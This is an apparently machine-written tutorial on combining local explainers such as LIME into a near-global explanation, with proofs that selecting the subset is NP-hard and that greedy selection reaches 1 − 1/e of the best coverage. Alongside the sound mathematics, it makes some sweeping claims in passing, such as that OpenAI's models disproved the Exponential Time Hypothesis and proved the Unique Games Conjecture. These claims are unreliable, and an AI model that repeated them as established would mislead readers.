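# Combining local explanations into a near-global explanation: why choosing the subset is hard, and how well heuristics do it

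## Local explainers, global explainers and the idea of combining them

A black-box model is a trained machine-learning model whose users cannot follow how it arrives at its outputs. Common examples are random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, and neural networks. Many explanation methods only require feeding the model inputs and recording its outputs. Many of these methods build a surrogate, a much simpler model that imitates the black-box model's outputs. A global surrogate imitates them for all inputs, while a local explainer does so only near one input, which is easier. A third approach combines a few local explainers that together account for most of the black-box model's behaviour. Its main difficulty is choosing which ones to keep.

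### How LIME builds a local explainer

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which remains the standard example of a local explainer. Suppose the input is a newsgroup post and the black-box model outputs the probability that the post is about atheism. LIME first represents the post as a row of ones, one for each word in it, whatever features the black-box model uses internally. It then creates thousands of altered copies by deleting random selections of words (a deleted word turns its one into a zero) and runs the black-box model on every copy. Each copy gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original post: exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ controls how fast the weight fades. The last step fits a linear model g to the copies by making this sum as small as possible:

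Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the black-box model, z is an altered copy and z′ is its row of ones and zeros.

The linear model may use at most K words, because a formula with thousands of terms would be too hard to understand. Finding the best K words exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues pick them with Lasso, a form of regression that drives most weights to zero, and then refit the remaining weights by ordinary least squares. The result is a short list of words, each with a positive or negative weight. In the atheism example, the classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, yet the words that drove one of its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

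Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that the important features were known, at most ten for any input. LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. But if the black-box model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well there. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that, on five datasets, the fit of LIME's linear explainers fell steeply as the black-box model grew more complex.

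### Rules, sufficient sets and counterfactuals

Other methods produce rules instead of weights. An anchor is an if-then rule that the input satisfies, and the black-box model almost always makes the same prediction for other inputs that satisfy it. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) defines an anchor's precision as the share of inputs satisfying the rule that receive the same prediction. It looks for the shortest rule with high precision, because each extra condition narrows the region where the rule applies.

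*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) proposes LORE, which uses a genetic algorithm to generate neighbours of the input, half with the same outcome and half with the opposite one. It trains a small decision tree on these neighbours and uses the branch that contains the input as the explanation. For a 22-year-old without a job who asks for a loan of 10,000, the rule might be "deny if age is at most 25, the applicant has no job and the amount is above 5,000". LORE also gives rules describing changes that would lead to the loan being granted.

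A minimal sufficient explanation, or abductive explanation, is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and removing any feature from the set breaks that guarantee. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) point out that such a set may still be larger than the smallest sufficient set, and that anchors are not proven sufficient because the method estimates precision from samples.

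A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would change the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. Unlike a LIME formula, a single counterfactual predicts nothing about other applicants, so any method for combining counterfactuals needs a different measure of success.

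### One surrogate or several

The simplest way to explain a whole black-box model is to train one small decision tree on its outputs. The tree gives an answer for every input, but it may imitate the model badly. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) compared global surrogate trees with trees fitted around individual inputs, allowing at most three successive splits in both cases. They measured the share of predictions on which each tree agreed with the black-box model.

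| Dataset | Global tree | Local trees |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.921 | 0.946 |
| South German Credit | 0.767 | 0.952 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.983 | 0.874 |
| Default Credit Card Clients | 0.921 | 0.994 |
| Australian Credit Approval | 0.905 | 0.991 |

Local trees do better than a global tree on four of the five datasets, by a wide margin on South German Credit and narrowly on Adult Income. The global tree does better on Give Me Some Credit. A bigger global tree helps a little. On Adult Income, agreement rises from 0.921 to 0.948 when the tree is allowed five successive splits. But the deeper tree is harder to read, because it can have up to 32 branches, while the shallower one has at most eight. If the function being explained is complicated, making the tree more and more faithful to it eventually makes the tree just as complicated.

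A small example quantifies the trade-off between fidelity, coverage and size. Let the black-box model be f(x) = x², and let the data be the ten inputs 0, 1, 2, …, 9. The local explainer for an input a is the tangent at a, 2ax − a². Its error at x is (x − a)², which is zero at a and grows with distance. We count an explanation as good enough at an input if its error there is at most 4, so each tangent is good enough up to two steps either side of a. The table assumes that each input uses the available tangent that fits it best.

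| Lines available | Inputs with error at most 4 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One global line fitted to all ten inputs, 9x − 12 | 4 of 10 | 6.4 |
| Local line at 4 | 5 of 10 | 8.5 |
| Local lines at 2 and 7 | 10 of 10 | 2.0 |
| Local lines at 1, 4 and 8 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| All ten local lines | 10 of 10 | 0 |

Two lines provide most of the benefit, and the other eight only reduce the average error from 2 to 0. The choice of those two matters a good deal, because lines at 2 and 3 would be good enough for only six inputs. Which of the single lines in the top two rows is better depends on whether one counts acceptable inputs or averages the error.

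The trade-off between fidelity and coverage also appears in real data. Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020) tested combined local explainers on healthcare data in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*. The combined explainers reached 90% fidelity when explaining multi-class predictions, compared with 70% for existing global methods, but they covered only 40–50% of the data, while the global methods covered all of it. Whether the combination is an improvement depends on what the user needs to know about the remaining 50–60%.

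*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) reports a less favourable result for local explainers on the Adult dataset. A single global linear model had a lower average error on unseen data than even the full sets of local explainers, although it was accurate enough for only about 60% of data points. Local explainers can be accurate enough for more data points than a global model and still have a higher average error.

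### The pool, the budget and the near-global explanation

Methods that combine local explainers by selection choose them from a candidate pool, which usually holds one explainer for each input in a dataset or in a sample of it. The example above has a pool of ten, while Seppäläinen and colleagues mostly work with 500. Filling the pool can be slow. On a 2016 laptop, LIME took under three seconds to explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest, but about ten minutes for a prediction of Google's Inception image network. At that rate, 500 explanations would take about three and a half days. The pool also depends on the method used to fill it, since, as *CFIRE* (2025) observes, different local explainers give different explanations of the same prediction.

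The budget, k, is the maximum number of local explainers that can be kept. Ribeiro and colleagues base it on how many explanations a person is willing to look at to understand a model. A near-global explanation is a small set of at most k local explainers that together account for most of the data, but not necessarily all of it.

A near-global explanation can summarise a black-box model's behaviour on the inputs somebody has checked, but extending it to the inputs between them requires a further assumption, typically that the model is smooth. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if the model could be any member of a sufficiently flexible class of functions, no finite number of local explanations rules out any of those functions with certainty. This is because a function can satisfy each explanation by changing on an arbitrarily small part of the input space.

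An explanation with several parts can also be built without selecting from a pool. *GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) divides the input space into boxes and fits a linear model in each, splitting a box further until the fit is good or too few sample points remain in it. The boxes cover every input, but their number depends on how irregular the black-box model is, not on how many a reader is willing to read. Other methods merge local explanations into new ones. For instance, *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) condenses rules that explain the verdicts of language models acting as judges.

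### Four meanings of coverage

Papers in this field use the one word "coverage" for at least four quantities, and a score of 90% means something different under each.

Feature coverage is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one chosen explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues use it in submodular pick, their greedy method for choosing which LIME explanations to show a person. Feature coverage does not account for prediction error. In the x² example, x is the only feature, so any one of the sloping lines in the pool achieves full feature coverage, even though it is good enough for at most half of the inputs.

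Li and colleagues maximise radius coverage, which is the number or share of data points within a set distance of a chosen explainer's centre. Computing it requires a sensible measure of distance between inputs. A point counts as covered even where the explainer gets it wrong, so Li and colleagues set a separate minimum for fidelity.

Seppäläinen and colleagues define loss coverage as the share of data points that at least one chosen explainer predicts within a set error tolerance. The middle column of the x² table counts these points. For that curve, a tolerance of 4 and a radius of 2 pick out the same points, because the error is the square of the distance. On most models the two measures differ, because a local line predicts well far outside its radius along a straight stretch and can fail well inside it beside a sharp bend.

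Rule coverage is the number or share of data points that satisfy the conditions of at least one chosen rule. For a single anchor, *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) defines coverage as the probability that the anchor applies to sampled inputs. Neither measure shows whether a rule is right. A rule with no conditions covers every data point, so rule coverage means little without a figure for precision.

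### Fidelity and proxy loss

Fidelity is how closely an explainer's outputs match those of the black-box model, even when those outputs are wrong. An explainer that reproduces the model's mistakes therefore scores well. For classifiers, fidelity is usually the share of inputs that both label the same way, as in the decision-tree comparison above. For numerical outputs, it is often R², the share of the variation in the black-box model's outputs that the explainer reproduces.

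Li and colleagues measure the fidelity of a set of explainers by scoring each one on the points within its own radius and taking the lowest score. One poor explainer therefore gives the whole set a low score. They consider this strictness appropriate in healthcare, where a minimum standard of care applies.

Seppäläinen and colleagues report fidelity as an average loss, so lower is better, a convention they themselves call somewhat paradoxical. Readers have to reverse the scale to compare their charts with those of other papers, so calling their figures losses is less confusing.

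Proxy loss is the average error when each data point is given the best-fitting chosen explainer. For a chosen set S and n data points,

proxy loss(S) = (1/n) × Σⱼ min over i in S of ℓ(gᵢ(xⱼ), f(xⱼ))

where gᵢ is a chosen explainer, f the black-box model and ℓ the error between their outputs. The last column of the x² table is the proxy loss of each set. It is an optimistic measure, because finding the best-fitting explainer for a point requires the black-box model's output at that point. For new inputs, Seppäläinen and colleagues find the nearest training point and use the explainer assigned to it. A low proxy loss therefore means that a suitable explainer is somewhere in the set, while a person with a fresh input still has to work out which one it is.

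### Why most of the pool is redundant

Most of the pool can be discarded because, in practice, neighbouring inputs often have nearly the same explanation. Seppäläinen and colleagues first noticed this with SLISEMAP, a method that arranges data points on a plane according to how similar their local explanations are. For most points, the explainer of any neighbour on the plane worked almost as well as the point's own. If the black-box model changes gradually, a line fitted at one input is still roughly right at the next. In the x² example, the lines at 2 and 3 are each good enough for five inputs, and they have four of those inputs in common.

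The overlap can be very large. On the datasets shown in Seppäläinen and colleagues' main comparison, five well-chosen explainers were nearly as accurate on unseen data as all 500, and sometimes more accurate. Five explainers picked at random did worse than the well-chosen five, and adding more well-chosen explainers brought little further gain.

A model that isn't smooth, with many abrupt changes, will need more explainers. The way a method writes its explanations can also hide redundancy. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) studied a model that classifies the nodes of a network, such as documents joined by citations, using the words in each document and in those nearby. Two documents in very similar surroundings can have sufficient explanations with no element in common, because each explanation names its own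 neighbours. Cavalcante and Rocha replaced the names with distances, so that an explanation refers to a word two links away rather than a word in a particular document. This allowed explanations of different documents to match, and a decision tree trained on them then produced a compact set of global rules.

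## Why choosing the best subset is hard, and what greedy selection guarantees

Choosing a few explainers to replace hundreds can be stated as either of two problems that computer scientists have studied for decades. Both treat each explainer as the set of data points it covers, and these sets can overlap. Maximum coverage is the problem of choosing k sets that together contain as many points as possible, which suits a reader who will look at five explanations at most. An auditor who must leave no case unexplained needs set cover, the problem of covering every point with as few sets as possible.

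Trying every subset quickly becomes impractical as the subsets get larger. A pool of 500 explainers has about 255 billion subsets of five, which a computer could check in about three days at a million per second. It has about 2.5 × 10²⁰ subsets of ten, which would take the same computer nearly eight million years. Seppäläinen and colleagues cut the pool to 100 explainers when they wanted the exact best subsets for comparison, which left about 75 million subsets of five.

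### A large search space is not enough

The number of subsets does not by itself make a problem hard. If no two of the 500 sets overlapped, there would still be 255 billion ways to pick five, but the best choice would be the five largest, which a computer can find almost instantly by sorting. When sets overlap, sorting by size may no longer find the best five, because how much each set adds depends on which others are selected. Another fast method might still exist, though, and counting subsets cannot rule it out.

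Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that one exists. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³, and theorists define "efficient" this way. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that efficient algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes". The problem "Do any k of these sets cover at least 400 points?" is in NP because, given the k sets, an efficient algorithm can count the points they cover.

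A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it. An efficient algorithm for any one NP-hard problem would therefore solve every problem in NP efficiently, and P would equal NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (Feige, 1998) notes that maximum coverage and set cover are both NP-hard, then proves much stronger results about them.

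Proving that a problem is NP-hard does not prove that it needs exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, is that one standard NP-hard problem about logical formulas does need exponential time. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved this hypothesis false in October 2026.

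NP-hardness also concerns budgets that can grow with the problem. If P ≠ NP, no method can find the best subset efficiently on every input as both the pool and the budget grow. But if the budget k stays at five, checking every subset of a pool of m explainers takes time proportional to about m⁵, which is polynomial. Finding the best five of 500 this way would take three days of computing.

### Disguising a coverage problem as a choice of explainers

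Choosing explainers by coverage is a case of maximum coverage, but this alone does not make it hard, since a hard problem can have easy cases. A proof of hardness has to go the other way and show how to turn every maximum coverage problem into a choice of explainers. Such a translation is called a reduction. Here it takes four steps, starting from any collection of m sets over n elements and a budget k:

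1. Create one data point for each element.
2. Create one explainer for each set.
3. Give each explainer a loss of 0 at the data points whose elements belong to its set, and a loss of 1 at all other data points.
4. Set the error tolerance to ½.

Each explainer is now accurate enough for exactly the data points that correspond to members of its set. Any k explainers therefore cover as many data points as the corresponding k sets cover elements, so the best k explainers correspond to the best k sets. The table of losses has only m × n entries, so it can be written out efficiently. An efficient algorithm for choosing explainers would then give an efficient algorithm for maximum coverage, and so for every problem in NP.

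For example, take the elements 1 to 8 and the sets A = {1, 2, 5, 6}, B = {1, 2, 3, 4} and C = {5, 6, 7, 8}. The reduction produces this table of losses:

| Explainer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Linear models can produce any table of this kind. Suppose each data point has its own feature, equal to 1 at that point and 0 at the others, and the black-box model outputs 1 at every point. Explainer A is then the formula x₁ + x₂ + x₅ + x₆. It outputs 1 at points 1, 2, 5 and 6, which is correct, and 0 at the other four, which is wrong by 1.

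The same construction shows that minimising proxy loss is NP-hard. When every loss is 0 or 1, the proxy loss of a selection is just the share of data points it leaves uncovered, so the selection with the lowest proxy loss is also the one with the highest coverage. Even getting within a fixed multiple of the lowest proxy loss is NP-hard. If some k explainers cover every point, the lowest proxy loss is zero, and an algorithm that promised at most ten times the lowest value would have to reach zero too. It would then reveal whether k sets can cover everything, which is the set cover problem. A guarantee for proxy loss therefore has to be about something else, usually how much of the possible reduction in loss an algorithm achieves. (Researchers have proved hardness theorems for summaries of counterfactual explanations as well.)

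### Real pools have structure

The black-box model in the reduction gives the same output at every data point, so it needs no explanation. The reduction proves that choosing the best subset is hard for some pools, but not that it is hard for the pools people actually build, which have a lot of structure, such as heavy overlap between neighbouring explainers.

Structure can make the best subset much easier to find, as the tangents to x² from the previous section show. Each is good enough up to two steps either side of its centre, and the aim is to cover all ten inputs with as few tangents as possible. The method starts from the leftmost uncovered input, 0. Of the tangents that cover it, the one at 2 reaches furthest right, up to 4. No other choice can be better, because there are no inputs to the left of 0 to cover. The next uncovered input is 5, and the tangent at 7 covers everything from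 there to 9. Two tangents are therefore enough, and the method finds them without comparing subsets. If the budget is too small to cover everything, a somewhat longer left-to-right calculation still finds the best selection efficiently. For each tangent and each number of tangents used so far, it records the most inputs that any selection ending with that tangent can cover.

This method fails in two or more dimensions because there is no left-to-right order to follow. Geometry can still help, however. Young (2008), in *Greedy Set-Cover Algorithms*, notes that some algorithms come substantially closer to the smallest cover than greedy selection does when the sets have a finite VC dimension in a suitable sense. The VC dimension measures how many different patterns of points a family of sets can pick out, and it is finite for balls in a fixed number of dimensions. This is encouraging for radius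 coverage on data with two or three features, but it gives little reason to expect a similar improvement on datasets such as Spam, which Seppäläinen and colleagues use and which has 57 features. Also, the points that an explainer predicts within a tolerance need not form a ball.

### Submodularity

Coverage has diminishing returns in every pool, however irregular. The more explainers a selection already contains, the less another one can add. In the x² example, the tangent at 3 covers five inputs on its own, but it adds only one input to a selection that already contains the tangent at 2. *Submodular Optimization*, the guide to apricot, a Python library for choosing subsets of data, gives the example of counting the different words in a collection of sentences. A new sentence adds fewer new words when the collection already has many.

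A function with this property is submodular. Formally, let F(S) be the value of a selection S. F is submodular if, whenever the selection S is contained in a larger selection T and e is an explainer outside T,

F(S ∪ {e}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {e}) − F(T)

The left side is what e adds to the smaller selection, S, and the right side is what it adds to the larger one, T. Coverage satisfies this inequality. The points that e adds to T are those in e's set that nothing in T covers. Because S is part of T, nothing in S covers them either, so e adds at least the same points to S.

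Coverage is also monotone, which means that adding an explainer never lowers it. Both properties still hold when some elements count for more than others, as features do in feature coverage, so they apply to all four kinds of coverage in the previous section. But the worst-case fidelity score that Li and colleagues use isn't monotone, because adding an explainer can lower it.

### Greedy selection, and how it can go wrong

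Greedy selection begins with an empty set and keeps adding the explainer that covers the most new points. To choose five explainers from 500, it counts an explainer's new points 500 + 499 + 498 + 497 + 496 = 2,490 times, while an exhaustive search would have to check 255 billion subsets.

Submodularity also lets an algorithm skip many of these computations. Althoff (2025), in lecture slides on submodular optimisation, describes a "lazy" version that sorts the candidates by their most recently computed gains. Gains can only shrink as the selection grows, so an old gain is an upper limit on the current one. The algorithm recomputes the gain of the top candidate. If that candidate still ranks first, no other candidate can beat it, so the algorithm doesn't need to check the rest.

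Greedy selection can miss the best subset because it never undoes a choice. In the earlier example with eight points and the sets A = {1, 2, 5, 6}, B = {1, 2, 3, 4} and C = {5, 6, 7, 8}, the best pair under a budget of two is B and C, which together cover all eight points. Each set covers four points, so the first step is a tie. If greedy selection starts with B or C, it finds the best pair. If it starts with A, either remaining set adds only two points, because A already covers half of each. It then ends with six points out of eight, or 75%.

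Greedy selection can fall short even without a tie. If each point is replaced with 100 copies and A also covers one copy of point 3, then A covers 401 points while B and C cover 400 each, so greedy selection has to start with A. It then adds C, which brings 200 new points, and finishes with 601 of the 800 points, just over 75%. Mount points out in lecture notes on set cover that bad examples for that problem also work without ties.

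### Proof of the greedy bound

In the worst case for a budget of two, greedy selection covers 75% as many points as the best two explainers. To prove the guarantee for a general budget k, let OPT be the number of points that the best k explainers cover, let G be the number that greedy selection has covered so far, and call OPT − G the gap.

1. The best k explainers cover OPT points between them. The current selection covers at most G of those, so adding all k explainers to it would bring at least OPT − G new points.
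2. Since k explainers bring these new points between them, at least one of the k must bring (OPT − G)/k or more.
3. Greedy selection takes the explainer that brings the most new points, so it does at least as well as that one. Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the gap.
4. The gap is OPT at the start, and at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of it survives each step. After k steps it is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × OPT.

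Greedy selection therefore covers at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ times as many points as the best possible selection.

| Budget k | Guaranteed share of the best possible coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 70.4% |
| 5 | 67.2% |
| 10 | 65.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |
| Any budget | more than 63.2% |

The last figure is 1 − 1/e, where e ≈ 2.718, because (1 − 1/k)ᵏ rises towards 1/e as k grows but never reaches it. In the eight-point example, the first step covers four of the eight points and the second covers two of the remaining four, so each step closes exactly half of the gap, which is the minimum the proof allows.

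Feige gives essentially this argument for coverage and calls it well known. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher had proved the bound for all monotone submodular functions in 1978 (Filmus, Schwartz and Smal, 2024, *Separating Coverage and Submodular*). In this general case, only the second step needs a different justification. Because returns diminish, the separate gains of the k explainers add up to at least their joint gain, so one of them must still provide at least 1/k of the joint gain.

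The guarantee compares greedy selection with the best k explainers in the pool, so it is weak when even those cover little of the data. If the best five cover 90% of the data, greedy selection of five explainers covers at least 60.5%. If the best five cover 50%, the guarantee drops to 34%, which is too little for a near-global explanation. The guarantee also requires knowing exactly which points each explainer covers, and it applies to those points rather than to new inputs.

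The guarantee is stronger if the reader is willing to look at more than k explanations. The proof still applies when greedy selection continues past k steps, and each further step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. Ten greedily chosen explainers therefore cover at least 89% as many points as the best five, and fifteen cover at least 96%. The inequality in the proof's third step can also be used to bound how far one particular selection is from the best, and this bound is often much tighter than the general one.

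### Limits on every efficient algorithm

Feige proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for maximum coverage in general can improve on greedy selection's guarantee of 1 − 1/e of the best coverage by any fixed margin, however small.

The proof starts from the fact that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable logical formulas, in which some assignment of true and false makes every clause true, from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a certain fraction of the clauses false. Feige turns each formula into a maximum coverage problem. If the formula is satisfiable, there are k sets that cover every point without overlapping. If it is far from satisfiable, any k sets overlap about as much as randomly chosen sets would, and cover at most slightly more than 63.2% of the points. An efficient algorithm that guaranteed 64% could therefore tell the two kinds of formula apart.

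This explains why 1 − 1/e appears in both the hardness result and the greedy guarantee. If each of p random sets contains a fraction 1/p of the points, the probability that a given point is in none of them is (1 − 1/p)ᵖ, the same expression as in the greedy bound.

Feige's theorem applies to budgets that can grow without limit, so for a small fixed budget, more computing can give a better guarantee. In *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) analysed algorithms that try every group of q starting elements and complete each group greedily. The table applies their formula to a budget of five, and its last column gives the number of coverage calculations for a pool of 500.

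| Starting groups tried | Guaranteed share of the best coverage | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain greedy selection) | 67.2% | 2,490 |
| Every single explainer | 74.7% | about 1 million |
| Every pair | 82.2% | about 190 million |
| Every group of three | 90% | about 21 billion |
| Every group of five | 100% | about 255 billion |

Trying each explainer as a starting point takes about 400 times as many calculations as plain greedy selection and raises the guarantee by 7.5 percentage points. Nemhauser and Wolsey proved that, for submodular functions in general, no algorithm whose number of calculations grows at the same rate can guarantee more. In the eight-point example, trying all three starting points finds the best pair.

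Better guarantees exist when the budget is a sizeable share of the pool. Filmus and colleagues show that an algorithm allowed to keep a fraction c of the pool can achieve 1 − (1 − c)^(1/c) of the best value. Keeping half the pool gives 75%, which they raise to 75.33% for coverage. Their result matters little here because five explainers out of 500 is 1% of the pool, where the formula gives 63.4%, less than greedy selection already guarantees for a budget of five. Both figures are far above the corresponding guarantee for a random selection, which is c itself, or 1% here.

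All these figures are for the worst possible pool. The apricot guide describes greedy solutions as very close to the best ones in practice. This fits the way the bad examples work, since greedy selection can lose much only if the pool contains a set that overlaps several better ones and is at least as large as any of them. But the guide's description isn't a proven guarantee, so the loss for a given pool has to be measured.

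### Covering every point

Set cover has no budget, so greedy selection continues until it has covered everything. If it starts with A, it needs all three sets to cover the eight points, although B and C alone would cover them.

The argument about the gap also limits how many sets greedy selection needs to cover every point. Suppose the smallest cover of n points uses k sets. Each greedy step covers at least 1/k of the remaining points, so at most n(1 − 1/k)ᵗ points remain after t steps. Once t reaches k × ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm, this bound is less than one, so no points remain. Greedy selection therefore uses at most about ln n times as many sets as the smallest cover.

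For 500 data points, ln n is about 6.2, so the guarantee is much weaker than the one for maximum coverage. Suppose five explainers could cover all 500 points. Each greedy step then leaves at most 4/5 of the uncovered points uncovered, so greedy selection is certain to cover 95% of the points within 14 steps but may need 28 to cover all of them. In the worst case the bound allows, it uses half of its explainers to cover the last 5% of the data, which is a good argument for accepting a near-global explanation instead of a complete one.

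Young gives a sharper bound for pools in which every set is small. If no set has more than s elements, greedy selection uses at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/s times the smallest possible number of sets. To prove this, let each set that greedy selection picks have a weight of 1, divided equally among the points it newly covers. When i points of a set in the smallest cover are still uncovered, greedy selection could cover i new points by picking that set. The set it does pick therefore covers at least i new points, and each gets a weight of at most 1/i. So the weights of the points in any set of the smallest cover add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/s. Since the smallest cover includes every point, adding this up over its sets gives the bound. If no explainer covers more than 20 points, greedy selection uses at most 3.6 times the smallest possible number of explainers, regardless of the size of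 the dataset.

Slavík showed in 1996 that when greedy selection has to cover n points, the subset it picks can be up to ln n − ln ln n times as large as the smallest possible one, with the ratio accurate to within an added constant. The simple bound of ln n is therefore close to the true worst case.

No efficient algorithm can improve on the logarithm either, assuming P ≠ NP. *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (Melder, 2021) traces the proofs. In 1994 Lund and Yannakakis ruled out efficient algorithms that guarantee a factor below about 0.72 ln n. Feige raised the limit to ln n, apart from lower-order terms, but had to make a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, that some problems in NP take more than slightly superpolynomial time. *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (Dinur and Steurer, 2013) removed the extra assumption. It proved that guaranteeing a factor any fixed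 percentage below ln n, however small, is NP-hard.

Each point sometimes lies in at most f sets, though this is less usual. For this case, Young describes a simple algorithm that finds a cover at most f times the size of the smallest one. It repeatedly picks an uncovered point and adds every set that contains it. OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing any constant factor below f is NP-hard for every fixed f of two or more. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the proof also means that even slight improvements on standard approximations are NP-hard for many problems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a separate, direct proof of the hardness result for f = 2.

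## Submodular pick: choosing explanations that show the important features

Ribeiro and colleagues published submodular pick in the same 2016 paper as LIME, and they call the combination SP-LIME. A LIME explanation helps a person decide whether to trust one prediction. To help the person decide whether to trust the whole model, submodular pick selects k inputs, and the person reads the explanation of each.

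Looking at inputs without explanations may not be enough to find a dataset's problems. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on newsgroup posts and still didn't notice the serious problems in that dataset. They therefore use the explanations to decide which inputs to show.

### From LIME weights to a selection

For text, the method has four steps:

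1. Run LIME on every input in the candidate pool and collect the results in an explanation matrix W. It has a row for each input and a column for each word. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute value of word j's weight in the explanation of input i, or 0 if the explanation doesn't use the word.
2. Give each word j an importance score, Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), which is the square root of its column total.
3. Define the feature coverage of a selection S as the sum of Iⱼ over all words j that have Wᵢⱼ > 0 for at least one input i in S.
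4. Use greedy selection to choose k inputs with high feature coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues want words that help explain many inputs to score higher. The square root moderates this, so a word with the same weight in 100 explanations scores ten times as much as a word with that weight in only one, not 100 times as much.

Here is an invented matrix for five posts and five words, with the importance scores in the last row.

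| Post | Posting | Host | God | church | evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Column total | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Importance | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With a budget of two, greedy selection compares these gains:

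| Post | Gain at the first step | Gain once post 2 is in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 2.2 | – |
| 3 | 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.9 |

It picks post 2 and then post 5. Post 1 had the second-highest gain at the start, but it adds nothing once post 2 is picked, because post 2 contains both of its words. Posts 2 and 5 together contain all five words, so their feature coverage is 3.1, the highest possible.

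### What the guarantee covers

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that maximising feature coverage is NP-hard, but that the greedy selection in submodular pick is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The proof in the previous section applies because the importance scores depend on the whole pool and stay fixed as the selection grows.

Computing the scores from the matrix doesn't make the problem any easier. Any maximum coverage problem can be written in this form, with each set as an explanation and each element as a word. If a word appears in m explanations, it gets a weight of 1/m in each of them. Every column total is then 1, every word has an importance of 1, and feature coverage is the number of words covered. LIME's limit on the number of words per explanation doesn't help much either, since maximum coverage remains NP-hard even when no set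 has more than three elements.

However, the guarantee covers only which features the reader sees, not fidelity or the number of inputs that the chosen explainers describe well. LIME can estimate how well each of its models fits, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing this estimate to the user, but submodular pick doesn't use it. A cautious user could discard the worst-fitting explanations before running submodular pick, and the guarantee would then apply to those that remain.

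If every explanation uses every feature, as in the x² example, greedy selection has no basis for choosing one explanation over another at any step. This can easily happen with tables that have few columns.

### Tiny weights and opposite directions

The selection in the example omits post 3, even though that post has the largest weight in the matrix, 0.48 for "God". Post 2 also uses "God", with a weight of only 0.01, but the formula gives the same credit for any weight above zero, so "God" counts as fully covered once post 2 is selected.

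LIME reduces this problem by keeping only the strongest few words of each explanation, but the tenth word of a short post can still have very little influence. A different objective would address the problem directly by having each word contribute its importance multiplied by its largest weight in the selection. Greedy selection then takes posts 1 and 3, which contain the largest weights for "Posting", "Host" and "God", and leaves out "evidence", which has little weight in any post. This objective is also monotone and submodular, so the 63% guarantee still holds.

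Submodular pick also loses information because the matrix stores absolute values. Suppose "God" has a weight of magnitude 0.48 in two posts, but makes the classifier lean towards atheism in one and towards Christianity in the other. A reader who saw both would learn that the word's effect depends on its context. But the two posts have identical entries for "God", so once submodular pick has chosen one, the word adds nothing to the value of choosing the other. Giving each word two columns, one for positive and one for negative weights, would fix this, and the objective would still be a weighted coverage function.

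### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick in one simulation and two studies with people, each time against picking inputs at random.

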